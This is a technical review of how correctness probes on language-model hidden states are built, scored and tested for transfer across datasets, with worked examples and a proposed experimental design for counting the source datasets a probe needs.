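# How many source datasets, and how varied, a transferable correctness probe needs

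## What a correctness probe is and how transfer is measured

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a probe can flag the doubtful ones with little computation. Probes are trained on graded answers, and a probe that works on one collection of questions often fails on another. Researchers therefore train probes on several collections and test them on one they kept aside. How many collections this takes, and how varied they must be, depends on where in the model the probe gets its input, whose answers it judges, and how researchers score it.

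### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which depends on that token and the text before it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) writes the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ as $h_{t,\ell}$. In the paper's main model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, and the last layer is layer 28. Researchers have long trained classifiers on hidden states. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) lists earlier work that used such classifiers to recover sentence structure, factual knowledge and sentiment. The model's weights stay fixed, so the classifier can only use information already in the hidden states.

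Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a typical method. They give the model a question and store the hidden state at the question's last token. They let the model answer, then mark the answer 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) against the reference. After thousands of questions, they fit a classifier to predict the marks from the stored states. To choose the layer, they set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, try every second or fourth layer, and keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. That layer is usually between the middle and the end of the model. Running the models took about 160 GPU hours, while fitting a probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, so nearly all the computing for an extra training dataset goes into running the model on it.

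Two linear classifiers dominate this work. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the hidden state into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log q_i + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the grade answer $i$ really received: $P(\text{correct} \mid h_i)$ if the answer was right, and one minus that if it was wrong. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which matters when each example has thousands of numbers.

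The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all. It averages the hidden states of the correct answers, averages those of the incorrect answers, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Both methods yield a vector of weights, called a direction, along which the probe separates correct from incorrect answers.

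Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Three correct answers have states (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three incorrect answers have states (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, $w$ = (3, 1), with length about 3.16, and the midpoint is (3.5, 1.5). A new answer at (4, 3) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1) / 3.16 = 0.95, so it is classified as correct. An answer at (2, 2) scores −1.26, so it is classified as incorrect. If logistic regression learned $\theta$ = (1.2, 0.4) and $b$ = −4.8, it would give these two answers probabilities of 0.77 and 0.17 of being correct.

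The two methods can disagree on real data because logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, can discount numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes with both methods on TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models answer truthfully. On unseen questions from the same dataset, logistic regression classified 82.3% of answers correctly and the difference of means 77.1%.

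### Before the answer or after it

A before-answer probe uses a hidden state from the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. An after-answer probe uses a hidden state from the end of the answer to predict whether that particular answer is correct. Azizian and colleagues, for example, use the token that ends the model's output or the one before it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with two quantities. P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, given only the question, and P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is right. They retrained the whole model to predict P(IK) and got P(True) by asking the model in words, so neither quantity came from a probe on fixed hidden states.

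The choice between a before-answer and an after-answer probe matters most when the model samples its answers at random, since it may then get the same question right on some tries and wrong on others. A before-answer probe gives all those tries the same score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting error in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. If the model gets a question right with probability $\mu$, the best possible before-answer forecast is $\mu$, and its squared error against a single graded answer averages $\mu(1-\mu)$, or 0.21 for a question the model gets right 70% of the time. An after-answer probe can in principle do better because it can use the answer.

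A probe can also take its input from partway through the output, as in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). Among 412 outputs that had stated no answer within 48 tokens, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 (a ranking score, explained below, on which random guessing scores 0.5). Predictions from surface features of the text scored 0.515. Only 45 of those outputs were wrong, so the size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain.

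### Written answers and own answers

Some experimenters feed the model right and wrong answers that they supply, called written answers. Others let the model generate its own answers and then grade them.

Researchers can easily balance the numbers of correct and incorrect written answers. Liu and colleagues took wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and for datasets without wrong options they mostly used GPT-4 Turbo to write convincing false answers. In a 2023 study, Azaria and Mitchell filled sentence templates with values from tables, so a false statement might be that hydrogen has the atomic number 34.

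A probe trained this way learns to distinguish true from false text in the model's input. This is related to predicting whether the model's own answer is correct, but the two tasks differ. The model might never have generated the false statement. It might not have learned the true one either, in which case the label describes the world and provides little information about the model. The method used to create the false answers can also leave traces that a classifier picks up. Kadavath and colleagues add that a model's own samples may lie close to the boundary of what it treats as plausible, which makes them harder to judge than someone else's.

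Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, measured both kinds with the same probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with one topic held out at a time, it reached 83% accuracy using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. When they trained and tested it on the model's own TriviaQA answers, accuracy at that layer was 59%. I would not attribute the whole drop to who wrote the answers, because they kept only questions that the model got right on about half of ten tries. Every remaining question had both right and wrong answers, so the probe could not use question difficulty to predict correctness.

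*LUMOS* (2026) uses a mixed design in which each question contributes a known correct answer and an incorrect one, taken from the model's own output where possible. A classifier trained on these answers might partly learn which text the model wrote rather than which answer is correct.

Even when the answers are the model's own, a good score does not show that the model has self-knowledge, meaning information about its success that an outsider could not get from the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained before-answer probes to predict one model's success from a different model's hidden states. In most comparisons, these did about as well as probes trained on the model's own states. This is less surprising given that the models succeeded or failed together on 75–80% of questions. On the questions where they differed, probes trained on a model's own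 states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found much the same with fine-tuned models. Given only the question, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B predicted Llama's success about equally well.

Whether a probe detects wrong answers or only hard questions matters for transfer, because the signs that a trivia question is hard may have no counterpart in algebra. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to catch bad answers, since a probe that detects hard questions still catches them.

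### Ranking answers and giving probabilities

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one. If a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2, there are six correct–incorrect pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

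Accuracy needs a threshold as well. With a cut at 0.5, the probe misjudges the answers at 0.4 and 0.6, for an accuracy of 60%. The Brier score treats each score as a probability $p_i$ and averages its squared distance from the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score in the example is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.172. Lower is better, and a probe that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

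On a new dataset, a probe can keep its AUROC while its probabilities become badly wrong, usually because the model's success rate is different. Suppose the model gets 93% of the training questions right but only 2% of the new ones. Suppose also that the hidden states for correct answers have the same distribution in both datasets, and that the same is true for incorrect answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given answer is right must then fall by a factor of about 650. A probe output of 0.93 should become 0.02, and an output of 0.99 should become 0.13. Since the same factor applies to every answer, their order does not change and neither does the AUROC.

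Those success rates come from Yang and colleagues, who trained a before-answer probe for the model Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems of which Olmo solves 93%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which Olmo answers 2% correctly, the probe's Brier score was 0.60. Random numbers would have scored 0.31, and a probe trained on SimpleQA itself scored 0.013. These scores are measured against the share of 100 sampled answers that are correct, which makes them lower than they would be against single answers. Yang and colleagues don't report a ranking score for this transfer, so the probe may have ranked the questions poorly too.

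Kadavath and colleagues report both measures. Their P(IK) predictor, trained only on TriviaQA, reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.987, and cut the Brier score to 0.042.

A shift in the hidden states can do similar damage. If all six points in the two-dimensional example move three units to the left, every correct answer still outscores every incorrect one. But all six scores are now negative, so a probe with its threshold at zero labels every answer incorrect, and its accuracy is 50%.

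A little labelled data is often enough to correct wrong probabilities. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their predictor with 5% of the new dataset and matched the calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset. But recalibration uses labelled examples from the test dataset, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities transferred unaided.

### Three distances of transfer

A source dataset supplies graded answers for training the probe. A target dataset is used only for testing, not for training or tuning. Claims that a probe "generalises" can involve targets that closely resemble the source or targets that differ greatly from it.

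Tests of a probe differ in how far the test questions are from the training data. The shortest distance is to new questions from a dataset already used in training, which is ordinary held-out testing. The next is to a new dataset of the same task, such as from trivia to questions about which country a city is in. The longest is to a new task, such as from trivia to mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' TriviaQA probe scored an AUROC of 0.80 on new trivia questions, 0.73 on the city questions and 0.53 on the mathematics questions in GSM8K.

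Liu and colleagues tested these distances with many source datasets, using three probes that differ in how close their nearest training data is to the target dataset. The cross-task probe trains only on datasets from other tasks. The cross-domain probe adds the other datasets in the target's task, and the in-domain probe also adds training examples from the target dataset itself.

Liu and colleagues use "task" to mean a group of similar datasets, while Azizian and colleagues use it for a single dataset. In the latter's results, probes transfer well among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and the biology questions, even though all four are question answering. A claim that a probe transfers to a new task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets it was trained and tested on.

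A transfer score should also be compared with a ceiling, the score of the same kind of probe trained on the target dataset itself. An AUROC of 0.75 is close to the best available if the ceiling is 0.78, but poor if it is 0.95. A pooled probe, trained on the combined examples of several source datasets, might close some of the gap between the transfer score and the ceiling, because the pool happens to include a dataset close to the target or because its variety pushes the probe towards a direction that many datasets share. The question is how much each added source dataset improves the score on an unseen one.

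## Designing a test of how many datasets are needed

To find out how much each added source dataset helps, plot the transfer score against the number of sources. With 12 possible source datasets and a budget of 2,400 graded answers (labels), the procedure is:

1. Choose target datasets from kinds of task that are absent from the sources.
2. Fix the probe's layer and other settings without using the targets.
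3. Draw many random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 sources.
4. Train a pooled probe on each subset, always with 2,400 labels in total.
5. Compute each probe's AUROC on every target, and train a probe on each target's own data to get the ceiling.
6. Plot the mean and spread of the scores against the number of sources.

Much of this design comes from domain generalization, the study of how to train a model on several data sources, called domains, so that it works on an unseen one. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test on images of handwritten digits. They raised the number of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed. At each count, they drew several random sets of source domains and trained on each set with three random seeds. They used the target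 domain only for the final scores.

### Which datasets to use

A target should come from a task that none of the sources covers. If a probe is trained on two of Azizian and colleagues' three sets of general factual questions and tested on the third, its score is little evidence of how it would do on a new task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much related datasets can matter, though its linear probes detect malicious prompts rather than wrong answers. The probes caught 71.1% of the prompts in two datasets of harmful requests when each dataset was held out alone, but only 44.6% when both were held out together. For two datasets of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), holding out both lowered the detection rate by only one point.

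Datasets built from the same material should count as one. If a pool already contains TriviaQA, adding a version with longer answers raises the count by one but hardly changes the variety, so the curve of transfer score against dataset count flattens too early. If the near-copy is a target instead, the transfer score comes out too high. Liu and colleagues trained on long-answer versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested on the short-answer versions, so on those two datasets their cross-task test is easier than a test on unrelated material.

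Overlap can also be hard to notice in a large collection. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, comes with about 90,000 extra training questions, many of which also appear in other benchmarks. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses part of MMLU's test set for training instead, so that the probe isn't trained on questions from its transfer tests.

Each dataset also needs enough right and wrong answers, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models' accuracy was in the middle range. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 target questions right, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.015, by a common approximation. If it gets only 20 right, the standard error is about 0.06. Comparing all the probes on the same questions cancels some of this noise, but probably not enough to make a target dataset with 20 right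 answers usable.

The list of source datasets should be longer than the largest subset tested. Eight sources give 28 pairs and 70 sets of four but only one set of eight, so the results at eight would have no spread. Twelve sources give 495 sets of eight, but two of these sets share more than five datasets on average, so the spread at eight would still understate how much the result would vary with entirely different sources.

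### Fixing the total number of labels

A pool of eight datasets usually has more labels than a single dataset, and more labels can help by themselves. There are two ways to set the budget:

| Source datasets | Fixed total | Fixed per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2,400 = 2,400 | 1 × 300 = 300 |
| 2 | 2 × 1,200 = 2,400 | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| 4 | 4 × 600 = 2,400 | 4 × 300 = 1,200 |
| 8 | 8 × 300 = 2,400 | 8 × 300 = 2,400 |

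If the total number of labels stays fixed as datasets are added, only the variety of the labels changes, so a rising curve means that variety helps. Fixing the number of labels per dataset makes variety and volume rise together, so the curve can't separate their effects on the score. It still shows how much someone would gain by grading answers from one more dataset.

Both designs are worth running. In the table, they are the same at eight datasets, and the difference between their scores at one dataset shows the effect of the number of labels alone. Suppose a single-source probe scores 0.58 with 300 labels and 0.62 with 2,400, and the eight-source probe scores 0.745. Then extra labels from the same dataset would have produced 0.04 of the 0.165 gain on the fixed-per-dataset curve.

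For their curve, Liu and colleagues took up to 800 training examples from each dataset, so the total could grow to nearly 33,000 as the pool grew to 41 datasets. They varied the number of examples per dataset in a separate experiment. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) kept the total number of examples fixed while studying how language models learn to follow instructions. Adding more kinds of instruction helped more than adding examples of each kind, although the main experiments used artificial symbolic tasks.

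Fixing the total limits which datasets can be used, because each source must be able to supply all 2,400 labels when it is used alone. *Latent Undertow* (2026), for example, pools 29 datasets, one of which has only 25 examples. A test using that collection would need either a smaller total or fewer sources.

The share of right answers should also be the same in every source. Suppose a model gets 90% of one dataset right and 20% of another of the same size. A classifier that only recognised which dataset a question came from would score an AUROC of 0.85 on the two combined. Datasets are easy to recognise, and Fomin's classifier did so from raw hidden states with 89.1% accuracy. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each source makes dataset identity useless for predicting the label. For the same reason, it is better to compute AUROC within each target and average the results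 than to pool the answers from all targets.

### Choosing the layer without the target

The best layer differs between datasets, so choosing the layer by its accuracy on the target dataset can raise that accuracy more than adding source datasets would. In Fomin's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, layers 27 and 31 had nearly the same average accuracy on held-out datasets, 82.3% and 81.8%. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, however, layer 27 scored 84.0% and layer 31 scored 71.4%. When comparing language models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its average score on the held-out datasets, which probably makes those scores slightly too high.

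The same problem has misled researchers before. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most of the gains domain generalization methods had shown on one image benchmark disappeared when researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes two ways to choose settings using only the source datasets. The simpler way is to hold out some examples from each source and pick the settings that do best on them. The other is to leave out each source in turn, train on the rest, test on the omitted source, and average the results. This is closer to the real problem of transferring to a new dataset, but it is impossible with a single source because nothing remains to train on. If only the larger pools used it, they would get better settings, and part of the rise in the curve would come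 from tuning rather than from the added datasets.

A cleaner solution is to reserve one dataset for choosing settings at every pool size and never use it as a source or target. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* includes this option. Reserving a dataset leaves one fewer for sources and targets, but the basis for choosing settings is then the same for every pool.

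The reserved data must come from a different dataset than the test data, not just contain different examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) decided when to stop training by checking examples that were not in the test set but came from the same distributions. In a transfer test, that would let information about the target into training.

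The size of the probe should not depend on the number of source datasets either. Liu and colleagues' method selects the most informative parts of the model separately for each dataset, so adding datasets would have given the probe more inputs. When they varied the number of datasets, they kept the total limit at 160 parts by dividing it equally among the datasets.

### A fair single-dataset baseline

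The first point on the curve should be the average score of all the single-source probes, because sources differ so much. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on one kind of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those statements, so it ranked the false statement above the true one in most pairs. If the curve started from that probe alone, almost any pool of sources would look good by comparison.

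Liu and colleagues report that their pooled probe beat a probe trained only on TruthfulQA by 14 percentage points. The TruthfulQA probe's accuracy on other datasets was close to guessing, and TruthfulQA's questions are unusual because they were written to attract common misconceptions. Without results for probes trained on other single datasets, it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point difference came from pooling and how much from comparing against a weak baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), on detecting deception, measures how much results vary with the training set by comparing probes trained on 11 alternative sets of factual statements, each with a different kind of content.

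The plot should also show the best single source for each target. If the pool beats the average source but not the best one, a builder who could identify the best source wouldn't need to pool. Builders usually can't identify it, because that takes labels from the target. Picking the highest of 12 noisy scores also tends to overstate that source's performance somewhat. A useful third comparison is the source that scores best on the reserved dataset, since a builder could make that choice in practice.

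Even with a fair average, scores can rise with the number of sources only because a larger pool is more likely to include the right dataset, not because variety helps. Suppose that only one of the 12 sources resembles the target, and that a probe scores 0.80 if its pool includes that source and 0.60 otherwise. A random pool of size $k$ includes it with probability $k/12$, so the mean scores for 1, 2, 4 and 8 sources are 0.62, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.73. Plotting each subset as its own dot would show two clusters, one at 0.60 and one at 0.80.

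### Finding the plateau and the share of the gap closed

The plateau is the smallest number of sources after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 AUROC, a rule that Checkervarty uses for the number of training examples. The share of the gap closed measures how far pooling moves the score from the single-source average towards the ceiling:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{pooled} - \text{single}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{single}}$$

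Here is an invented example with a ceiling of 0.85:

| Source datasets | Mean AUROC | Gain from doubling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.745 | 0.005 | 54% |

The plateau is at four sources, because going from four to eight adds only 0.005. Eight sources close (0.745 − 0.62) / (0.85 − 0.62) = 54% of the gap to a probe trained on the target, so performance can plateau well before it reaches that probe's level.

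This percentage depends strongly on the baseline. The same pool would appear to close 70% of the gap if the experimenter had tried only one source and it had scored 0.50, but it would close 19% against a best single source of 0.72.

The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which researchers use when a weak model supervises a stronger one (defined in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025). *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats this measure as invalid when the baseline beats the ceiling, and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that it becomes unreliable when the two are close. For example, if the single-source average were 0.62 and the ceiling 0.65, an error of 0.01 in the pooled score would change the share by 33 percentage points. With several targets, it is safer to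 average the scores before computing a single share, so that a target with a tiny gap can't dominate the result.

The ceiling should be measured with the same layer and number of labels as the pooled probes, on questions left out of its training data. If the model answered each question several times, all the answers to a question must go together in either the training set or the test set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) groups its data by source question for this reason. Checkervarty computed ceilings by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until each fifth has been the test set. One of his three ceilings was still rising at the largest training size, so he reported it as a lower bound.

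A threshold of 0.01 is small compared with the noise in most experiments. Checkervarty drew eight random training sets at each size and found a standard error of 0.005–0.01 for the gain between neighbouring sizes, enough to move a plateau by one step. Whole datasets probably vary more than samples of examples. If scores at each count had a standard deviation of 0.04, eight independent draws would give the gain a standard error of 0.02, and 100 draws would reduce it to about 0.006. The extra draws take little compute because the language model runs only once on each dataset. Fitting 100 probes takes less than five hours at Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' speed.

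The score can level off early and rise again as more sources are added, so an early flat stretch is not necessarily a plateau. With one standard training method, Nguyen and colleagues measured about 51% accuracy on the target with both three and five sources, then 68% with seven and 72% with nine. Someone who stopped at five would have concluded that adding more sources did not help. Likewise, the invented example supports a plateau at four only within the range tested, and a run with 16 sources could show a further rise. If going from four sources to eight had still raised the score by more than 0.01, the correct conclusion would be that the plateau lies beyond the range tested.

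### Why a leave-one-dataset-out test is not enough

A leave-one-dataset-out test is a good check on whether a probe transfers. It trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Across four language models, Fomin's probes scored 0.08–0.165 higher in AUROC under ordinary cross-validation than under this test.

But it gives a score only for the largest number of sources. Fomin tested on 17 datasets, after merging two that used the same instructions and kind of attack, and trained each probe on the other 16. The result can't show whether four sources would have done as well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* trains on four datasets and tests on the fifth, so it gives a score for four sources but none for one or two.

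A test that leaves out one dataset at a time can, with little extra work, show how transfer changes with the number of source datasets. For each dataset left out, the experimenter removes its close relatives, then draws training subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the rest. Every dataset serves as a target, which makes good use of a small collection.

### How mistakes show up in the results

**Leakage.** If a source shares questions with a target, the target's score jumps whenever that source is in the pool, and may come close to the ceiling with that source alone. Searching for near-identical questions finds the simplest cases. Fomin found that 10.5% of examples had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts. Related questions with different wording are harder to find. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava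 and colleagues (2026) had a language model check samples of their training and test data for the property meant to appear only in the test data. The model usually flagged less than 1% of the training sample, mostly by mistake.

A probe might learn length or format cues, such as that long answers are usually wrong. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that question-answering datasets share many such shortcuts, so these cues can transfer to a new dataset, and training on more datasets may even reinforce them. Grading can make this worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that if length biases both the grader and the score under test, the AUROC is consistently wrong, and averaging more results won't fix it.

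A simple check is to train a classifier on length and format alone and plot its curve beside the probe's. If the two curves rise together, the probe may be learning little beyond length and format. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses regression to remove the part of the probe's score that length, difficulty, problem source and numeric answers can predict, then computes AUROC on the remainder. This can also remove real information about correctness, since hard questions do get more wrong answers, so it makes sense to report AUROC both before and after the adjustment.

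A test has too few target datasets if dropping one moves the plateau. Fomin's probes for Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies between 43% and nearly 100% on different held-out datasets, so an average over two or three could vary widely depending on which were chosen. The ranking of targets may also differ between language models. On one dataset of attacks through software tools, accuracy was 98.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0% for Qwen 3.5 2B. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also recommends several test domains because settings are harder to fit to many targets than to one.

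If researchers add datasets one at a time in a single order, a jump in performance at the fourth dataset may be due to that dataset rather than to having four. If so, the jump would move with that dataset in a different order. Researchers can address this by shuffling the sources many times, taking the first 1, 2, 4 and 8 from each shuffle, and averaging the gains. Within each shuffle, the larger pools contain the smaller ones, which usually makes the estimate less noisy than comparing unrelated pools.

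## How far a probe trained on one dataset transfers

A probe trained on one dataset usually works on closely related datasets and often fails on the rest. Published transfer scores range from no better than guessing to almost as good as a probe trained on the target dataset, so how well a probe transfers before more sources are added depends heavily on which source comes first. Real differences between datasets explain some of that range, but the choice of layer and threshold also explains a good deal of it.

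### Starting from TruthfulQA

The best-documented failure to transfer comes from Liu and colleagues (2024), who trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA with written answers. Its accuracy fell from 82.28% on new TruthfulQA questions to an average of 54.44% on eight other datasets of short factual questions, summaries and sentence completions, where guessing gives 50%. The highest of the eight scores was 62.26%, on choosing the ending of a short story.

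A more flexible classifier did little better. Retraining the whole language model on TruthfulQA gave 79.50% on that dataset and 56.51% on the others. The eight datasets could still be judged to some extent, since the same model reached 63.31% on them when prompted in words to say whether each answer was right. The weakness therefore seems to come from the training data rather than the restriction to a linear probe.

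The probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below 50% on only one other dataset, which covers cause and effect (46.50%). This suggests the probe did not simply learn that familiar-sounding claims are wrong, which it could have done because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions. That cue would be misleading on most other datasets and should push accuracy on them well below 50%.

Alternatively, the probe's ranking may have transferred even though its threshold did not. The difference-of-means probe's accuracy was between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight datasets. Scores like these could come from a useless ranking or from a shift in the hidden states that made the threshold wrong. Liu and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

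Another 2024 experiment, on Llama 2 13B Chat, largely avoided the threshold problem and found much better transfer. The best probe recovered 92.8% of the accuracy available from training on each target directly. For most datasets, the test was whether the probe scored the right answer to a question above the wrong ones, so a shift in scores across the whole dataset did not affect the result.

The 92.8% is also from the best of about 1,500 probes, which covered 18 source datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers, whereas the TruthfulQA result is for a single source fixed in advance. The typical probe did worse, as only 36% of those from middle and late layers recovered over 80% of the accuracy. Recovered accuracy also makes weak probes look good. If each question has two answers and the ceiling is 85% accuracy, guessing recovers 59% of it.

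### Starting from TriviaQA

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues started from a much broader source and used the models' own answers. They trained before-answer probes on TriviaQA for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on five other datasets. Three of these ask for a single fact: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, or the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and the word problems in GSM8K. The AUROCs were:

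| Model | TriviaQA | Notable people | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
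| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.842 | 0.665 | 0.834 | 0.557 |

For five of the six models, the trivia probe did better on cities than on TriviaQA, probably because cities are an easier target. It also scored high on simple sums, so numbers alone don't make it fail. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the models got only 11–44% of them right without prompts designed to encourage reasoning.

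The probes learned more than which topics are hard. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared them with classifiers trained on an embedding of the question's text, which contains nothing about the model's internal state. The classifiers did better than the probes on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but worse on questions about cities and notable people for all six.

The ceilings are available only as accuracies, with the threshold set on the training data. These accuracies evidently weight right and wrong answers equally, since the TriviaQA probes that failed on GSM8K score 0.50 even for models that get almost 90% of the problems wrong. Probes trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.65–0.67, so a probe can predict correctness there to some extent, though the TriviaQA probes did not. On cities, the TriviaQA probe for Llama 3.3 70B transferred almost completely, scoring 0.797 against a ceiling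 of 0.808.

For Ministral 8B on cities, the probe had an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of exactly 0.500, against a ceiling of 0.774. It ranked the questions well but classified them no better than chance because its threshold was wrong. The same problem might explain the TruthfulQA result.

Probes trained on 2,560 TriviaQA examples did as well as those trained on all 48,540, and even 160 examples gave a fairly good direction. But their scores on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size, so adding more TriviaQA questions did not help them transfer to it.

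Probing a different layer improves transfer in some models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the TriviaQA probe's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.499 at layer 76 of 80, the best layer for TriviaQA, and 0.625 at layer 32. Moving two layers raised the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.678 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while changing the layer added only about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Choosing these layers required GSM8K labels, so the improved scores are optimistic, but they suggest that part of the transfer failure comes from using the layer that works best for TriviaQA.

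Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on each of the other datasets. Probes trained on the cities and notable people datasets sometimes transferred well, but TriviaQA was the best source overall, which they attribute to its variety. Probes on the 70B model transferred well between more pairs of datasets than probes on the other models did.

TriviaQA isn't always the best source, though. In *TriLens* (2026), it came last of four, with a mean AUROC of 0.826 on the other three datasets. SQuAD 2, a reading-comprehension dataset, gave 0.863, and the hallucination benchmark HaluEval gave 0.859. The method applies the model's output layer to every layer's hidden state and measures how uncertain the resulting next-token prediction is, rather than using the hidden states directly.

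In that comparison, the choice of input mattered more than the choice of source dataset. The uncertainty measure averaged 0.848 over all 12 pairs of different datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a small network that takes hidden states as input, averaged 0.678 on the same pairs and 0.778 when trained and tested on the same dataset.

### Which datasets transfer to each other

Azizian and colleagues trained an after-answer probe on each of seven datasets and tested every probe on all seven. Probes trained on the three sets of general factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, transferred among those sets. BioASQ (biology questions) fell outside this group, as did the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP (simple arithmetic questions). The pattern was similar in three language models, at two layers and at two token positions, so the choice of layer is unlikely to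 explain it. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better to each other's datasets.

Subject matter is a better guess than question format for why the factual datasets group together, though seven datasets are too few to be confident. In these experiments, TriviaQA and SQuAD questions both came with a passage to read, yet TriviaQA grouped with two datasets of plain questions.

Transfer can be much worse when the tasks have less in common. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on each of six domains: trivia, legal cases, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgments and security flaws in code. Across five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC averaged 0.783 on the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the other five.

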